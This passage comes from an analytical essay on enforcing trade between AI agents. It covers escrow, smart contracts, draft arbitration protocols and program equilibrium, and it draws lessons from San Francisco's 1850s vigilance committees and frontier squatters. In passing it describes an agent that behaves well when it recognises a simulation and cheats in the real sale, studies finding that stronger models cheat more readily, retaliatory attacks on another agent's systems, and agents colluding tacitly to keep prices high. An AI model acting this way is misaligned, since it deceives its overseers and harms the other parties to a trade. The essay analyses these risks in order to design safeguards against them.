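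Somebody has to keep a copy of the document, because a fingerprint can confirm it but cannot recreate it. The protocol also leaves the terms to the parties. If the seller wrote "supplied as is, with no promise of completeness", the record will prove that the buyer's agent accepted exactly that. The Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a draft from before the launch, required a seller to provide only a link to the terms. The fingerprint was optional, so a seller could comply and leave no proof of what the terms had said on the day of the sale.

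The association itself states that the protocol does not make an agreement enforceable. It also does not block bad payments or correct an agent's mistakes. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* lists four things that a court or arbitrator would need to know: who is behind an action, whom they acted for, what the parties agreed, and what authority the agent had. The protocol deals mainly with what the parties agreed. Contract law is less of an obstacle, since America's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already allows electronic agents to form contracts that no person has reviewed.

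### Who should hold the $500?

Under escrow, a third party holds the $500 until the seller has done what it promised, so a seller that sends nothing isn't paid. This works even against a cheat that has changed its name, because it doesn't depend on the seller's past conduct or the prospect of future trade.

But escrow can give the buyer a chance to cheat instead. If the buyer alone decides when to release the money, it can copy the file, declare it worthless and take the $500 back. A shop can demand a faulty television back before it gives a refund, but a seller of files can't be sure that the buyer has deleted every copy.

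*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for disputes between the principals of AI agents, handles this with a deadline. An outside company, such as the payment firm Stripe, would hold the buyer's money and release it to the seller unless the buyer disputed the purchase within 72 hours, the limit for a purchase of this size. A buyer that wanted to keep both the file and the money would therefore have to pay a fee to file a false complaint.

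Honest sellers have to wait for their money under this rule. A seller making a hundred $500 sales a day would always have about $150,000 in escrow. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, another draft from before the launch, recommends escrow only for high-value purchases. For frequent small purchases, it suggests checking before or around the time of payment whether the seller delivered what it promised, because a dispute afterwards would cost too much. If the parties expect to keep trading, it suggests relying on reputation.

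### When a program releases the money

A smart contract can replace the escrow company. It is a program on a blockchain that can receive tokens and pay them out under fixed rules. The travel company's agent might send it $500 in stablecoins, which go to the seller if the file passes certain checks within a day and back to the buyer if it doesn't. Neither company can then stop the payment by changing its mind.

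Payment depends on the checks the parties choose. Stone's draft lets them agree on a pattern the text must match, a required layout for the data, or a small program to run on the file. They can also require a person to review it. If the travel company's agent asked only for a count of rows, the file would pass with 10,000 and the seller would collect the full $500. A better check would also count the empty cells and find 3,000.

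The seller could get past that check too by writing "9 to 5" in every empty cell. To find out when a restaurant really opens, somebody has to phone it or look at its website. The smart contract can do neither, so it has to rely on a report from an outside source, which programmers call an oracle. A data file is usually too big to store on a blockchain, so even the row count tends to come from an oracle. If the seller can bribe the oracle for $100, it will collect $500 for a worthless file even though the contract runs exactly as written.

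A program can also move only what it holds. If the travel company prints the false hours in a guidebook and spends $20,000 on a new edition, the contract can return at most $500. The contract could require the seller to deposit $20,000 beforehand, but few sellers would lock up that much money for a $500 sale.

Smaller deposits can still make honesty the better choice for each trader, whatever the other does. Suppose the two traders in the payoff table each put up 1.5, and a cheat forfeits this deposit to an honest partner. Cheating an honest partner now brings 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 from honest trade. Being honest with a cheat brings −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, more than the 0 from cheating back.

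Haupt and co-authors have studied learning agents that can write contracts of this sort, committing themselves to transfer rewards to one another. The software that runs a simulated game can record every move and carry out the transfer without mistakes, but it is harder to check whether the restaurant data is accurate. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes another 2026 study, which tested binding contracts, repeated play, reputation and outside mediators on agents built from language models. That study found that models with stronger reasoning cheated more readily in games played only once, so the need for enforcement may grow as models improve.

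### Can code replace a sovereign?

Some designers want smart contracts to do much more than hold a payment. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) address the problem that agents with different owners have no common authority over them. A buyer, for example, can write instructions for its own agent but not for the seller's. They propose that the agents themselves debate and vote on rules. These rules then become smart contracts that anyone can read, which Ruan and Zhang call "the law itself".

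In AgentCity, ordinary software does the work within those contracts, and humans judge what goes wrong. Every agent has an identified human owner, who ultimately receives the rewards and penalties. Agents also put up stakes, which are deposits they can lose, and programs freeze work that looks suspicious. Ruan and Zhang built the system for an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents sharing a limited pool of resources, and businesses do not yet trade on it.

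*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a larger design to end the "logic monopoly", an agent's power to plan its work, carry it out and then judge the result itself. Ruan would separate these jobs, as a constitution separates the legislature, executive and courts. Smart contracts would enforce the rules and confiscate the stakes of agents that broke them. A "Judicial DAO" (a decentralised autonomous organisation, whose rules run as programs on a blockchain) would hear disputes. Ruan illustrates the design with a detailed but untried plan for a financial settlement between several countries.

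These designs offer a kind of enforcement without a sovereign, because a contract that holds an agent's stake can take it without a judge or a sheriff. That is an advantage when the two companies are in different countries. But somebody still has ultimate control. In AgentCity, humans write the foundational contracts, and only humans can change them. Official "clerk" agents identify the participants and turn the agents' decisions into code, and for now the participants have to trust these clerks.

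Ruan acknowledges that more work is needed on when everyone would accept a DAO's rulings. Both authors may also have an interest in the proposal, since they work at the NetX Foundation and the larger design depends on a NetX token for its stakes and penalties.

AgentCity would help the travel company see which services had worked on its order. Ruan and Zhang measure this by the share of connections between services that a principal can see. If the order passed through 20 connections and the company could see 8, the share would be 0.4. AgentCity records every connection on a public ledger, which raises the share to 1. The company could then find out which service supplied the opening hours, and under what deadline. Ruan and Zhang concede that the ledger does not show what happens inside each service, so the company still could not tell whether that service had looked up the hours or invented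 them.

### A ruling within four hours

If the agreed checks missed the problem, somebody has to judge whether the file was good enough. Stone's protocol is one of two drafts for making that judgment on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, so a draft on the site has not necessarily been adopted by the IETF, and each one lapses after six months.

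Stone leaves some disputes to code, such as whether a signature is valid or an agent exceeded its mandate. Disputes about quality or unclear instructions go to arbitrators. For the restaurant data, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The travel company's agent notices the blanks and flags them. Only the company itself can file a dispute, and it has 72 hours to do so.
2. The company pays a filing fee of 10% of the price, or $50. The $500 stays in escrow.
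3. A random draw selects arbitrators from a list that SwarmSync, Stone's company, maintains. A purchase of up to $1,000 goes to AI arbitrators, and a larger one to humans.
4. The arbitrators consider the evidence and have four hours to rule. They can give the money to the seller, return it to the buyer, or split it. Suppose they give the seller $350 and return $150 for the 3,000 blanks.
5. Either company can appeal within twelve hours, for a fee of $75. Five new arbitrators hear the appeal, and four of them must agree.

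Later arbitrators would have to look up earlier rulings on similar orders and either follow them or explain why the new case was different. Over time the rulings would become case law, although SwarmSync would have chosen all the arbitrators.

Stone's own example is a hard case. An agent is told to book a $250 hotel room in Portland, but its instructions do not name the state. The principal wants Oregon, and the agent books Maine. The arbitrators return $175 to the principal and give the hotel $75. This seems harsh on the hotel, which supplied the room the agent ordered. A court might well have let the hotel keep the full $250 if the agent appeared to have authority to book.

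The fee would also discourage small claims in this example. The principal paid $25 to file and forfeited half because it recovered only part of the price. If arbitrators treated the travel company in the same way, it would get $150 back and forfeit $25. If only 200 rows had been blank, a fair refund would be $10, but the company would still forfeit $25 by claiming it. A seller could therefore leave out nearly 5% of every order with little fear of a complaint. Basing the fee on the amount in dispute would reduce this problem, but it would not help a buyer who had lost 8 cents, since the minimum fee is $1.

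The parties would have to choose in advance what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. One part of the draft refunds the buyer, while another recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing a new panel, so that a buyer can't win by knocking the arbitrators offline.

Stone expects many disputes to come from vague orders. The draft cites figures from Kleros, an arbitration service that runs on a blockchain, in which about 40% of cases concerned what the parties had specified rather than what anyone had done. Stone also consulted a panel of nine agents. Two dissenting members estimated the chance that a typical order would include adequate checks, one at 25% and the other at 35–45%. These are guesses, and Stone wants a 90-day pilot to measure the real figure before anyone relies on the protocol.

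### What makes a ruling bind

A ruling on the $500 takes effect because whoever holds the money follows it. The judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model had to give a cheat a reason to pay, but here the loser doesn't have to pay anything, because the money is already in escrow. If the data company thinks the arbitrators were wrong, it has to go to court to get its $150. Without escrow, the travel company would have had to sue. Neither is likely to sue over a $500 purchase, so whoever gets the money first will usually keep it.

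Stone's arbitrators can only divide what is in escrow, so they could not order the seller to pay $20,000 for the reprinted guidebook. The other draft, *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), allows broader awards. In one example, a customer claims $5,000 because a service took longer than the promised 200 milliseconds to respond. The parties submit signed and dated logs, a panel of AI or human judges decides, and the loser has thirty days to pay. If the other side ignores the customer's claim, the panel may rule without hearing from it.

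Someone still has to make the loser pay. Kotecha's draft lets an award name a smart contract to carry it out, but that works only if the contract holds enough money. Otherwise the winner needs a court. Courts generally enforce arbitration awards because the parties agreed to arbitrate, and under the New York Convention, a treaty, they often enforce awards from other countries too. According to the Legal Context Protocol, awards under the American Arbitration Association's commercial rules are enforceable in over 170 countries.

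This is much less certain for a ruling that AI arbitrators made in four hours. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports on an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI, though one decision does not settle the matter elsewhere. Stone, too, requires each principal to sign an agreement to arbitrate but forbids users of the protocol to present the agreement as a guarantee that a court will enforce the ruling.

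The table compares the three protocols.

| | What it records | Who decides a dispute | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Arbitration Association (Legal Context Protocol) | The terms in force at payment | Whoever the terms name | Whether the goods were any good |
| Stone | Mandates, checks, evidence and rulings | Code, AI arbitrators or humans | Consumers, foreign trade and losses above the price |
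| Kotecha | Claims, evidence and awards | AI or human judges, as agreed | A sure way to make the loser pay |

Only some of this is in use. Anyone can adopt the Legal Context Protocol, but Stone's protocol is still a proposal. Kotecha's draft lapsed in April 2026, although Kotecha describes a service by the company Consulate as its first working deployment. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers a panel of arbitrators for smart-contract disputes (*AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract, and Digital Asset Disputes*). The AAA also has an AI arbitrator, which started with construction disputes argued entirely in writing, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026).

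None of these organisations has published how many disputes between AI agents it has settled. Kotecha's draft includes a directory entry for an AI arbitrator with 15,420 completed cases, but the entry is a made-up example of the format.

### Agents that read each other's code

The travel company would need much less of this if its agent could read the seller's code before paying and see that it would deliver. Hadfield and Koh's example of two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves comes from research on program equilibrium. Howard introduced the idea in 1988, and Tennenholtz developed it formally in 2004 (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, *Program equilibrium*, 2011).

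Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. The basic program is the one in Hadfield and Koh's example. With the payoffs from the earlier table, it does as follows:

| Opponent | What happens | Basic program gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Both are honest | 1 | 1 |
| A program that always cheats | Both cheat | 0 | 0 |
| A copy with one extra space | Both cheat | 0 | 0 |
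| A program that is always honest | Only the basic program cheats | 2 | −1 |

The best reply to the basic program is therefore a copy of it, so two copies are in equilibrium. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support many other bargains, including unequal ones, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure alone.

Honest trade is still not certain. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that every equilibrium of the ordinary game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs. If the seller submits a program that always cheats, the buyer can do no better than cheat too. Each player will submit an honest program only if it expects the other to do the same.

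The table's third row shows a more practical weakness. Two programmers who both want honest trade will get nothing if one of them leaves an extra space in the code. A program could instead run the other program and copy its behavior. But if both programs do this, each run starts another, and neither program ever reaches a decision.

Adding a little randomness solves that problem. Suppose a program is honest one time in ten without checking, and otherwise runs the other program against itself and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that is honest without checking. Each program above it in the chain copies that result, so both end up honest, even if their programmers wrote the code differently. Against such a program, one that always cheats gains 2 one time in ten, an average of 0.2, while an honest one would earn 1.

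In practice, programs have had trouble reading one another's code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, programs in a 2013 tournament received each other's code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top entries ignored it. The organisers of a later tournament gave the programs a safe way to simulate their opponents. AI agents may do better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs for such games after seeing their opponents' code. The models developed ways of analysing the code and adapted their strategies.

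Those models wrote short programs that another player could read in full. The travel company's agent would have to read an agent built on a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training. Its owner might treat both the model and the instructions as trade secrets. Even with full access, nobody can yet reliably predict from those numbers what the agent will do in a new situation. Running copies of it in simulation would help, but an agent that recognised the simulation could behave well there and cheat in the real sale.

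The seller could also show one program and run another. Ruan's design addresses this with secure hardware, in which a protected part of a chip certifies which program it is running. The buyer would then have to trust the chip's maker, and would know only that the seller had not swapped the program.

This kind of reading works much better on smart contracts than on agents, because smart contracts are often short, their code is public, and everyone can see which version will run. The travel company's agent could read the contract before paying and confirm that it would release the $500 only for a file with no blanks. But the agent could not tell from the code whether the data company had the missing hours or would fill in 3,000 cells with "9 to 5".

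## Punishment by force: vigilance committees and their victims

Escrow and deposits don't deter burglars, who have put up no money to lose. In the 1850s, San Francisco merchants used vigilance committees to punish burglars and others they considered criminals, hanging some and banishing many more. The committees competed with the city's existing government, which already had police, courts and elected officials.

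### The committee of 1851

San Francisco had about 23,000 people in 1851, most of them young men who had arrived in the previous two years. It had 75 policemen and no secure jail. In May a fire destroyed much of the city, and many residents blamed arsonists from Britain's penal colonies in Australia. On June 9 a group of businessmen adopted a constitution and resolved that no thief, burglar, arsonist or murderer would escape punishment through legal quibbles, weak prisons or corrupt police.

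According to Morriss, a new member of the committee needed a recommendation from an existing one, had to satisfy a qualification committee, and paid $5. Membership soon passed 500, but an executive committee of about twenty made the decisions. When members arrested a suspect, a subcommittee heard the evidence and recommended a sentence. The executive committee then decided, and the general membership voted to approve its decision. Three men on a subcommittee could also order someone out of the city without a trial.

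The committee's first case took a few hours. On June 10 several men caught John Jenkins, an Australian, rowing away with a merchant's safe, and they took him to the committee instead of the police. When some members hesitated, another reminded them that "we are here to hang somebody". William Coleman, a merchant and committee member, recalled in *The San Francisco Vigilance Committees* (1891) that he asked the others to wait at least until sunrise. They refused and hanged Jenkins that night. The penalty itself was legal, since California then allowed the death penalty for grand larceny.

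A coroner's jury named several committee members as responsible for the death. The committee replied by publishing the names of others the jury had missed. A prosecutor might have charged a few men with murder, but charging a large part of the city's merchants would have been much harder.

In all, the committee arrested 91 people. It hanged four, whipped one, deported fourteen to Australia, ordered fourteen more to leave California, handed fifteen to the courts and released at least 41. Morriss takes the releases as evidence of real safeguards, but they also mean the committee had seized dozens of people against whom it could find no good case.

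An earlier trial gives a better idea of how reliable such hearings were. In February robbers had beaten a merchant named Jansen unconscious in his store, and a crowd gathered to lynch a suspect named Burdue. Coleman persuaded the crowd to try Burdue on the spot and promised a hanging before sunset if the jury convicted. Coleman prosecuted the case, but the jury could not agree, and he talked the crowd into leaving Burdue with the county officers. Forty years later Coleman still wrote that the evidence had left no room for doubt.

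Burdue was innocent. He resembled James Stuart, a robber whom the committee caught in July and who confessed before it hanged him. By then the regular courts had made the same mistake as the amateurs and convicted Burdue, but he was still in jail, so they could release him.

In August the sheriff used a court order to take two prisoners from the committee. A few days later members seized them from the jail during Sunday church services and hanged them. By autumn most members had gone back to their businesses.

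### The committee of 1856

On May 14, 1856, a city supervisor named James Casey shot James King, a newspaper editor who had attacked him in print. King died six days later. Charles Cora, a gambler who had killed a federal marshal, was already in jail. His first jury had failed to agree on a verdict, and King's paper had blamed bribery.

Coleman agreed to lead a new committee if he could have absolute control. Members swore to protect one another and keep the committee's business secret, took numbers in place of names, and drilled in military companies. Four days after the shooting, about 3,500 of them surrounded the jail, and the sheriff gave up Casey and Cora. The two could call witnesses at their trials but could not have outside lawyers. The committee hanged both on the morning of King's funeral.

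*The Inflation of an Overdone Business* (Senkewicz 1979) puts the committee's membership at 6,000, while Coleman puts it at 8,000. The committee hanged two more men and banished about thirty others, many of them accused of stuffing ballot boxes, threatening to kill them if they returned. It paid the banished men's fares, and Coleman complained that some of those sent first class later sued, while those sent in steerage never did.

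According to Commonplace's *Sex, Vigilantism, and San Francisco in 1856*, the committee also searched homes illegally, seized federal weapons and suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a judge decide whether a detention is lawful. The governor had privately told Coleman to go ahead quickly, but then changed his mind and declared the city in a state of insurrection. By then, most of the local militia had joined the committee.

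David Terry, a justice of the state supreme court, stabbed one of the committee's officers during a struggle over arms. The committee imprisoned Terry and tried him for nearly a month. It convicted him of assault, but it could not easily justify hanging him because the officer had recovered, so it let him go.

The committee held a farewell parade on August 18. Its supporters then formed the People's Party, which won the autumn elections by two to one and governed the city until 1867. Candidates generally had to have supported the committee publicly. Committee members had hanged men outside the law and would have been in danger if their opponents ran the courts. Commonplace describes the party as partly a protection against prosecution. Issel and Cherny, in *Politics and the Vigilance Committees*, quote an aide of Coleman's who wrote in 1860 that a return to the old ways would be "certain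 death to many of us".

### Checking the case for the committees

The defenders argue mainly that the courts had failed. *The 1856 Committee of Vigilance* (1925), an admiring article from the *San Francisco News Letter*, reports 489 murders in California in the first ten months of 1855 and only six legal executions. Those figures cover the whole state, including Los Angeles County, which, according to Teaching American History, is thought to have had the highest murder rate in American history in the 1850s. The murder total is therefore weak evidence about San Francisco, and the execution count does not show how many killers went to prison.

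The end of San Francisco's great fires may not show that the committee deterred arsonists. The city had six such fires between December 1849 and June 1851, and then no more on that scale for decades. But the last one broke out on June 22, eleven days after the committee hanged Jenkins. Owners were also replacing tents and wooden buildings with brick, which would have limited the damage whether or not the committee deterred anyone.

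Morriss, who is sympathetic to private law, calls the first committee's claim to have stopped crime shaky. Someone committed a murder in broad daylight the day after one of the hangings, and widespread lawlessness had returned by November 1852. Alexander (2021) argues in *Buying Time* that strict tax collection caused yearly recessions in San Francisco and that crime followed the tax calendar. If so, a short lull after a hanging might have had another cause, and comparing the months just before and after it could be misleading.

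The critics' figures are no better. Senkewicz concludes that there was no crime wave before the second committee, but he relies on other historians' investigations and gives no count of robberies or murders in the city. On the courts, Issel and Cherny cite William Tecumseh Sherman, the future Civil War general, who ran a bank there in 1856. He thought that one of the city's judges was as good as any in St. Louis and that its juries were fair, but he had opposed the committee and was writing almost thirty years later. Still, Cora's hung jury does not prove bribery; a hung jury had also saved Burdue.

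According to the 1925 article, the reformers cut the city's spending from $2,646,000 in 1853 to $353,000. Some of the difference may have been graft. But the merchants also wanted low taxes even if city services suffered, and they governed under a charter that their Democratic opponents had helped write in 1855.

Senkewicz himself explains the committee by the merchants' commercial troubles. San Francisco's importers had ordered far more goods than the city could use, and prices had collapsed. The importers had tried to raise prices by holding back flour and coffee, but failed. John Nugent, editor of the *Herald*, argued that the committee gave indebted merchants an excuse not to pay their suppliers in the East. News of an uprising would also frighten those suppliers into sending fewer ships, and the merchants could then sell their stocks for more.

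The importers had a motive, but the evidence that they acted on it is weak. Senkewicz points out that friendly newspapers never answered Nugent, and that thousands of men could hardly have organised so quickly without a plan. But many of them had belonged to the first committee and knew how to run one. Nugent had also first warned that the uprising would ruin business, and only later decided that this was its aim. If the plan was to end the glut, it did not work, because almost half of these importers had left the city by 1860.

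The political case against the committee is much stronger. Most of the men it banished were Irish Catholic Democrats, it excluded nearly all Irish Catholics from membership, and its supporters took over the city government within months. They may have sincerely believed they were fighting corruption, since they saw the Democratic Party as its source.

The vigilantes had a better claim of necessity in Bannack, a gold camp in what is now Montana, where the nearest regular courts were hundreds of miles away. In January and early February of 1864, vigilantes there and in nearby camps hanged at least twenty men, including Bannack's sheriff, Henry Plummer, whom they accused of leading a gang of robbers. Morriss accepts that the gang murdered at least 102 people, and he considers the committee a success. But the figure goes back to Thomas Dimsdale, a newspaper editor who wrote in defence of the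 vigilantes. The later historians Ruth Mather and Fred Boswell argue that the vigilantes hanged the wrong men.

Vigilantes in both Montana and San Francisco relied partly on the confessions of men they were about to hang. Stuart agreed to name his associates because "there are some of them I will get even with anyway". A condemned man has nothing to lose by lying about his enemies, and nobody can question him again after the hanging.

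### Who had no protection

The first San Francisco committee deliberately excluded manual workers and punished mainly Australians. Outside the city, frontier force fell hardest on people American settlers did not accept as community members at all.

American miners drove Mexicans, Chileans and others off rich ground, and in April 1850 the legislature gave them a legal means of doing so. It charged every foreign miner $20 a month for a licence, more than three days' pay for a hired miner earning $6 a day. Thousands of Mexicans and Chileans left the diggings, and storekeepers lost their customers. The state repealed the tax in 1851, then introduced a smaller one in 1852 that collectors took mostly from Chinese miners. In 1854 the state supreme court ruled that Chinese witnesses could not testify against white people, so a Chinese miner robbed by a white man had no case if the only witnesses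 were Chinese.

Some outsiders had protection because insiders profited from them. In 1855 the legislature imposed a $50 tax, aimed at the Chinese, on each passenger who was ineligible for citizenship. The official in charge, Edward McGowan, let about ninety-six Chinese passengers land without collecting it. When legislators demanded his removal, seventy-six San Francisco individuals and firms defended his policy, half of them importers or commission merchants. Senkewicz explains that the merchants saw the Chinese as customers, whereas miners saw them as competitors. The merchants' gratitude to McGowan, a Democrat, did not last, and in 1856 the committee tried to arrest him.

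Native peoples had no such allies, because settlers wanted their land rather than their trade. Hill (2019), in *"Half-breeds," squatters, land speculators, and settler colonialism in the Des Moines-Mississippi confluence*, describes 119,000 acres in Iowa that the government reserved in 1824 for families of mixed Sauk, Meskwaki and white descent. (The first word of the title was the official term, which Hill calls racist.) Squatters overran the tract after 1833. The Sauk, the Meskwaki and the families petitioned to have the squatters removed, but the squatters stayed. Land companies that had bought the families' shares later won most of their lawsuits but could not get the squatters out either.

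In California, federal commissioners signed eighteen treaties in 1851 and 1852 that promised Native nations reserved land, and the Senate rejected them all. State law barred courts from convicting a white man on a Native person's testimony. California also paid volunteer companies to attack Native communities, and Congress later repaid most of the cost. The Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870, through disease, hunger, forced labour and killing. Much of this was public force, with the state paying to clear land for squatters it could not evict.

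### Violence where title was uncertain

Large parts of California already had owners under Mexican law. Spain and Mexico had granted about 750 tracts, mostly for cattle ranches, and the United States had promised to respect them. An 1851 law required the owners to prove their titles, which took seventeen years on average. Meanwhile, squatters moved in, hoping the courts would reject a grant so that they could buy the land from the government.

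Clay (2005), in *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence*, searched newspapers, letters and court records and found squatters on 71 of 750 claims. On 14 of those 71, someone was injured or killed, or lost property to an attack. Including threats and armed stand-offs raises the number to 25. Newspapers were more likely to report a gunfight than a quiet departure, so 14 in 71 may exaggerate how often squatting led to violence.

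Squatters preferred large claims and counties with valuable land. Where there were squatters, violence was more common in counties with higher land values, which fits the theory that people fight harder for a bigger prize. It was also more common far from San Francisco, perhaps because owners near the city faced so many squatters that they avoided provoking them. Threats followed neither pattern, and Clay suggests this is because they were so easy to make.

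Owners could go to court, but they did not always win, and winning did not always get them their land back. In one court they won 37 of 47 ejection cases. In Santa Cruz County, an owner found that every juror belonged to the local Squatters' League. In 1861 squatters with a cannon forced a sheriff's posse to back down near San Jose, although the US Supreme Court had already upheld the owner's title. Owners used force too. One family hired a man for $100 to take possession of its ranch. While the squatters were out, their house "in some mysterious manner, caught fire".

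The uncertainty also reduced farming. In 1860 counties with land grants produced less per acre than other counties, and the gap narrowed over the next thirty years as the courts settled titles. Leases would have let squatters plant safely and owners collect some rent, but Clay found them on only 13 of the 71 claims. Solidarity among squatters, which helped Iowa's land clubs defend their claims, made compromise harder in California. One squatter who accepted the owner's title wrote that all but one of his neighbours had become his enemies.

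The miners Umbeck studied avoided fighting because they could foresee who would win. In the squatter wars, the result depended on a court ruling years away, and both sides could expect to win. A registry for AI agents would create the same trouble if it took months to decide which of two agents owned an asset and let both use it in the meantime.

### Why the power to punish is a power to extort

In the late 1840s each Californian town had an alcalde, an official who acted as mayor, judge and often lawmaker. Walter Colton, the alcalde of Monterey, wrote that such power "never ought to be confided to one man". *California Without Law* (Goode and Caragozian, 2023) quotes him alongside residents who complained that alcaldes followed their own notions of justice.

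An official who can punish without review can also demand payment for not punishing. Suppose a committee can banish a shopkeeper whose business is worth $10,000. If he trusts the committee to leave him alone afterwards, he is better off paying any bribe below $10,000, whether he is honest or a thief. Having a court review every banishment protects the innocent only as far as the court can tell them from the guilty. If it blocks nine in ten banishments of innocent people, an honest shopkeeper risks an average loss of $1,000 and will pay no more than that, while a thief will still pay up to $10,000.

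The merchants in Milgrom and colleagues' model could refuse a corrupt judge because the worst he could do was make them lose one trade. It is harder to refuse a committee that hangs people.

Protectors had already turned to extortion in San Francisco. According to Issel and Cherny, businessmen had hired the Hounds to protect property and keep order. By the summer of 1849 the gang was raiding stores and restaurants and telling the owners to "charge it to the Hounds". A group of citizens arrested the gang and banished several of its members.

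There is no good evidence that the committees of 1851 and 1856 sold pardons, but other people exploited the fear the committees created. In 1851 someone sent forged banishment orders to several people, including lawyers, and the committee tried to find the forgers. Members also used that fear to silence critics. When a wealthy man insulted the committee in a hotel bar, a member ordered him to come and answer for it, and let him off only after he begged and promised to be more careful.

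The committees had some internal checks. The membership voted on death sentences, prisoners could call witnesses, and enough members were publicly known for coroners and opponents to name them. The strongest check was probably time, since the merchants could not guard a fort and run a business indefinitely. The outside checks were a sheriff's writ, a governor and a supreme court justice, but the committees hanged the sheriff's prisoners, recruited the governor's militia and locked up the justice.

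### How one AI agent could punish another

An AI agent cannot hang or banish anyone, but it could retaliate in several ways against an agent that had cheated it. These methods differ in whose permission it would need.

| Punishment | Whose permission it needs | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to trade | Its own principal's | Little harm if there are other buyers, much if everyone joins in |
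| Reporting to the other agent's principal | Nobody else's, if the principal is known | Rivals can send false reports |
| Revoking access | The platform's | The platform may be a competitor |
| Freezing funds | That of whoever holds or issues the money, or a court's | An honest agent may be unable to pay its bills |
| Damaging the other's systems | The state's, which private parties almost never get | The damage may hit the wrong party |

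Refusing to trade is the mildest of these punishments. If one buyer in a hundred stops dealing with a seller by mistake, the seller loses about 1% of its sales. The buyer also loses a supplier, which gives it a reason to be careful.

Reporting an agent to its principal can work well when the agent has gone against the principal's wishes, because the principal can correct or replace it. It does nothing when the principal told the agent to cheat. Reports also take almost no effort to send, so a dishonest seller could send a thousand false ones about a rival, much as someone in 1851 sent out banishment orders in the committee's name. Requiring a signature and a small deposit with each report would make this more expensive.

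Revoking access is the nearest equivalent of banishment. A marketplace can close an agent's account, and a cloud company can cut off its computing power. An agent whose customers mostly use one marketplace may have nowhere else to trade. But this punishment, like the judge's book, works less well when agents can easily take new names. A platform can also banish honest agents, as the committee banished Irish Democrats. An appeal to someone outside the company would help, but only if the company had agreed in advance to accept the result.

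A punisher that wants to freeze an agent's money needs the cooperation of whoever controls the money, unless the agent has put up a deposit. A bank can block an account, and some stablecoin issuers can stop a wallet from moving its tokens. Speed matters because a thief can empty a wallet in seconds, but the length of the freeze matters too. If an agent has $200 and needs $50 a day for computing, a one-day freeze may stop it from working altogether, even if it gets every cent back. A short freeze that lapses unless an independent reviewer extends it would limit the harm from a false accusation.

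Without authorisation, the last option is a crime in the United States and most other countries, even against an agent that cheated first. It also risks the kind of mistaken identity that nearly killed Burdue, because a wallet does not identify its owner and a cheat may be using an innocent company's machines. The victim may strike back at whoever seems responsible, and two programs that keep answering each other's attacks could do a great deal of damage before a person noticed.

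### When a boycott becomes a cartel

Refusing to trade is much more powerful when many traders do it together. The day after Casey shot King, Nugent used his newspaper, the *Herald*, to oppose forming a new committee. More than two hundred readers cancelled their subscriptions within hours, and auctioneers withdrew their advertising under pressure from the importers. The next day's paper was half its usual size. The boycott required no force, and each merchant was free to advertise where he liked.

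The same importers could not cooperate to keep prices up. A coffee cartel of January 1854 collapsed in less than a month. Up to a hundred people might hold stocks of the same goods, and a steamer left for the East every two weeks. Importers short of cash had to send money on it, so they sold cheaply before their rivals could stop them.

AI agents might not have this difficulty. Suppose twenty agents sell weather forecasts for 10 cents each, and each forecast costs 4 cents to make. Each agent sells 100 a day and earns $6. If one cuts its price to 9 cents and takes all 2,000 sales, it earns $100 a day. But suppose the agents also buy raw measurements from one another, and the other nineteen stop supplying the price-cutter within a minute. It then earns about 7 cents before it runs out of data and nothing afterward, so it does better to keep its price at 10 cents.

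The agents could use the same shared blacklist to punish a seller that takes money and delivers nothing. The list works equally well for either purpose, and those who run it decide what counts as cheating. They may even believe that a low price is unfair, as guilds often have.

American law generally lets a business choose its trading partners but may forbid competitors from jointly refusing to deal with someone. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers who would not sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild had sent inspectors into the shops and set up its own tribunal to decide which dresses were copies. The Court held that the boycott was unlawful even if the copying was wrong.

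A shared blacklist would be harder to abuse if it admitted only unpaid judgments, with the evidence for each, from arbitrators who did not compete with the accused. A price-cutter could then show that it had broken no agreement. But each trader could still choose not to deal with it, and if the nineteen agents had all learned separately that such refusals kept prices high, there might be no list or agreement to find.

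## How private rules became public law

When state officials reached a frontier, they found people already holding land and gold under their own rules. Congress turned the main rules of the squatters and miners into statutes. Judges in Colorado worked local mining customs into public law case by case. In Nebraska, members of a land club had forced a settler to sign away his farm, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave it back to him.

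### What Congress adopted

The squatters of Johnson County wanted to buy their farms at $1.25 an acre without facing rival bidders. From 1830 Congress passed several temporary acts that let people already living on public land do this. The Preemption Act of 1841 made the arrangement permanent and extended it to future settlers. A settler could live on surveyed public land, improve it, and then buy up to 160 acres at the minimum price before any auction.

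Congress took the clubs' main rule and left out their generous limits. Johnson County had allowed 480 acres, while the Act required the buyer to live on his 160 and to swear that he had not agreed to pass them on to somebody else. After 1841, a settler who wanted one farm could usually rely on the land office, so a club was most useful to people who wanted more than the Act allowed. (Clubs still had an honest use on land that surveyors had not reached, which the Act did not at first cover.)

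In *The Distributive Politics of Squatters’ Rights*, Murtazashvili tests two explanations for preemption. A government that wanted revenue would sell land at competitive auctions, which would also pass it to whoever valued it most. A government under pressure from organised groups would hand out cheap land by rule. Congress set up land auctions in 1785 and then repeatedly weakened them, so he calls preemption "a remarkable example of successful rent seeking". He adds that squatters won because they had the strongest groups, and that arriving first gave them no political advantage by itself. The Sauk and Meskwaki had been on the land far longer but lacked political influence because no congressman needed their votes.

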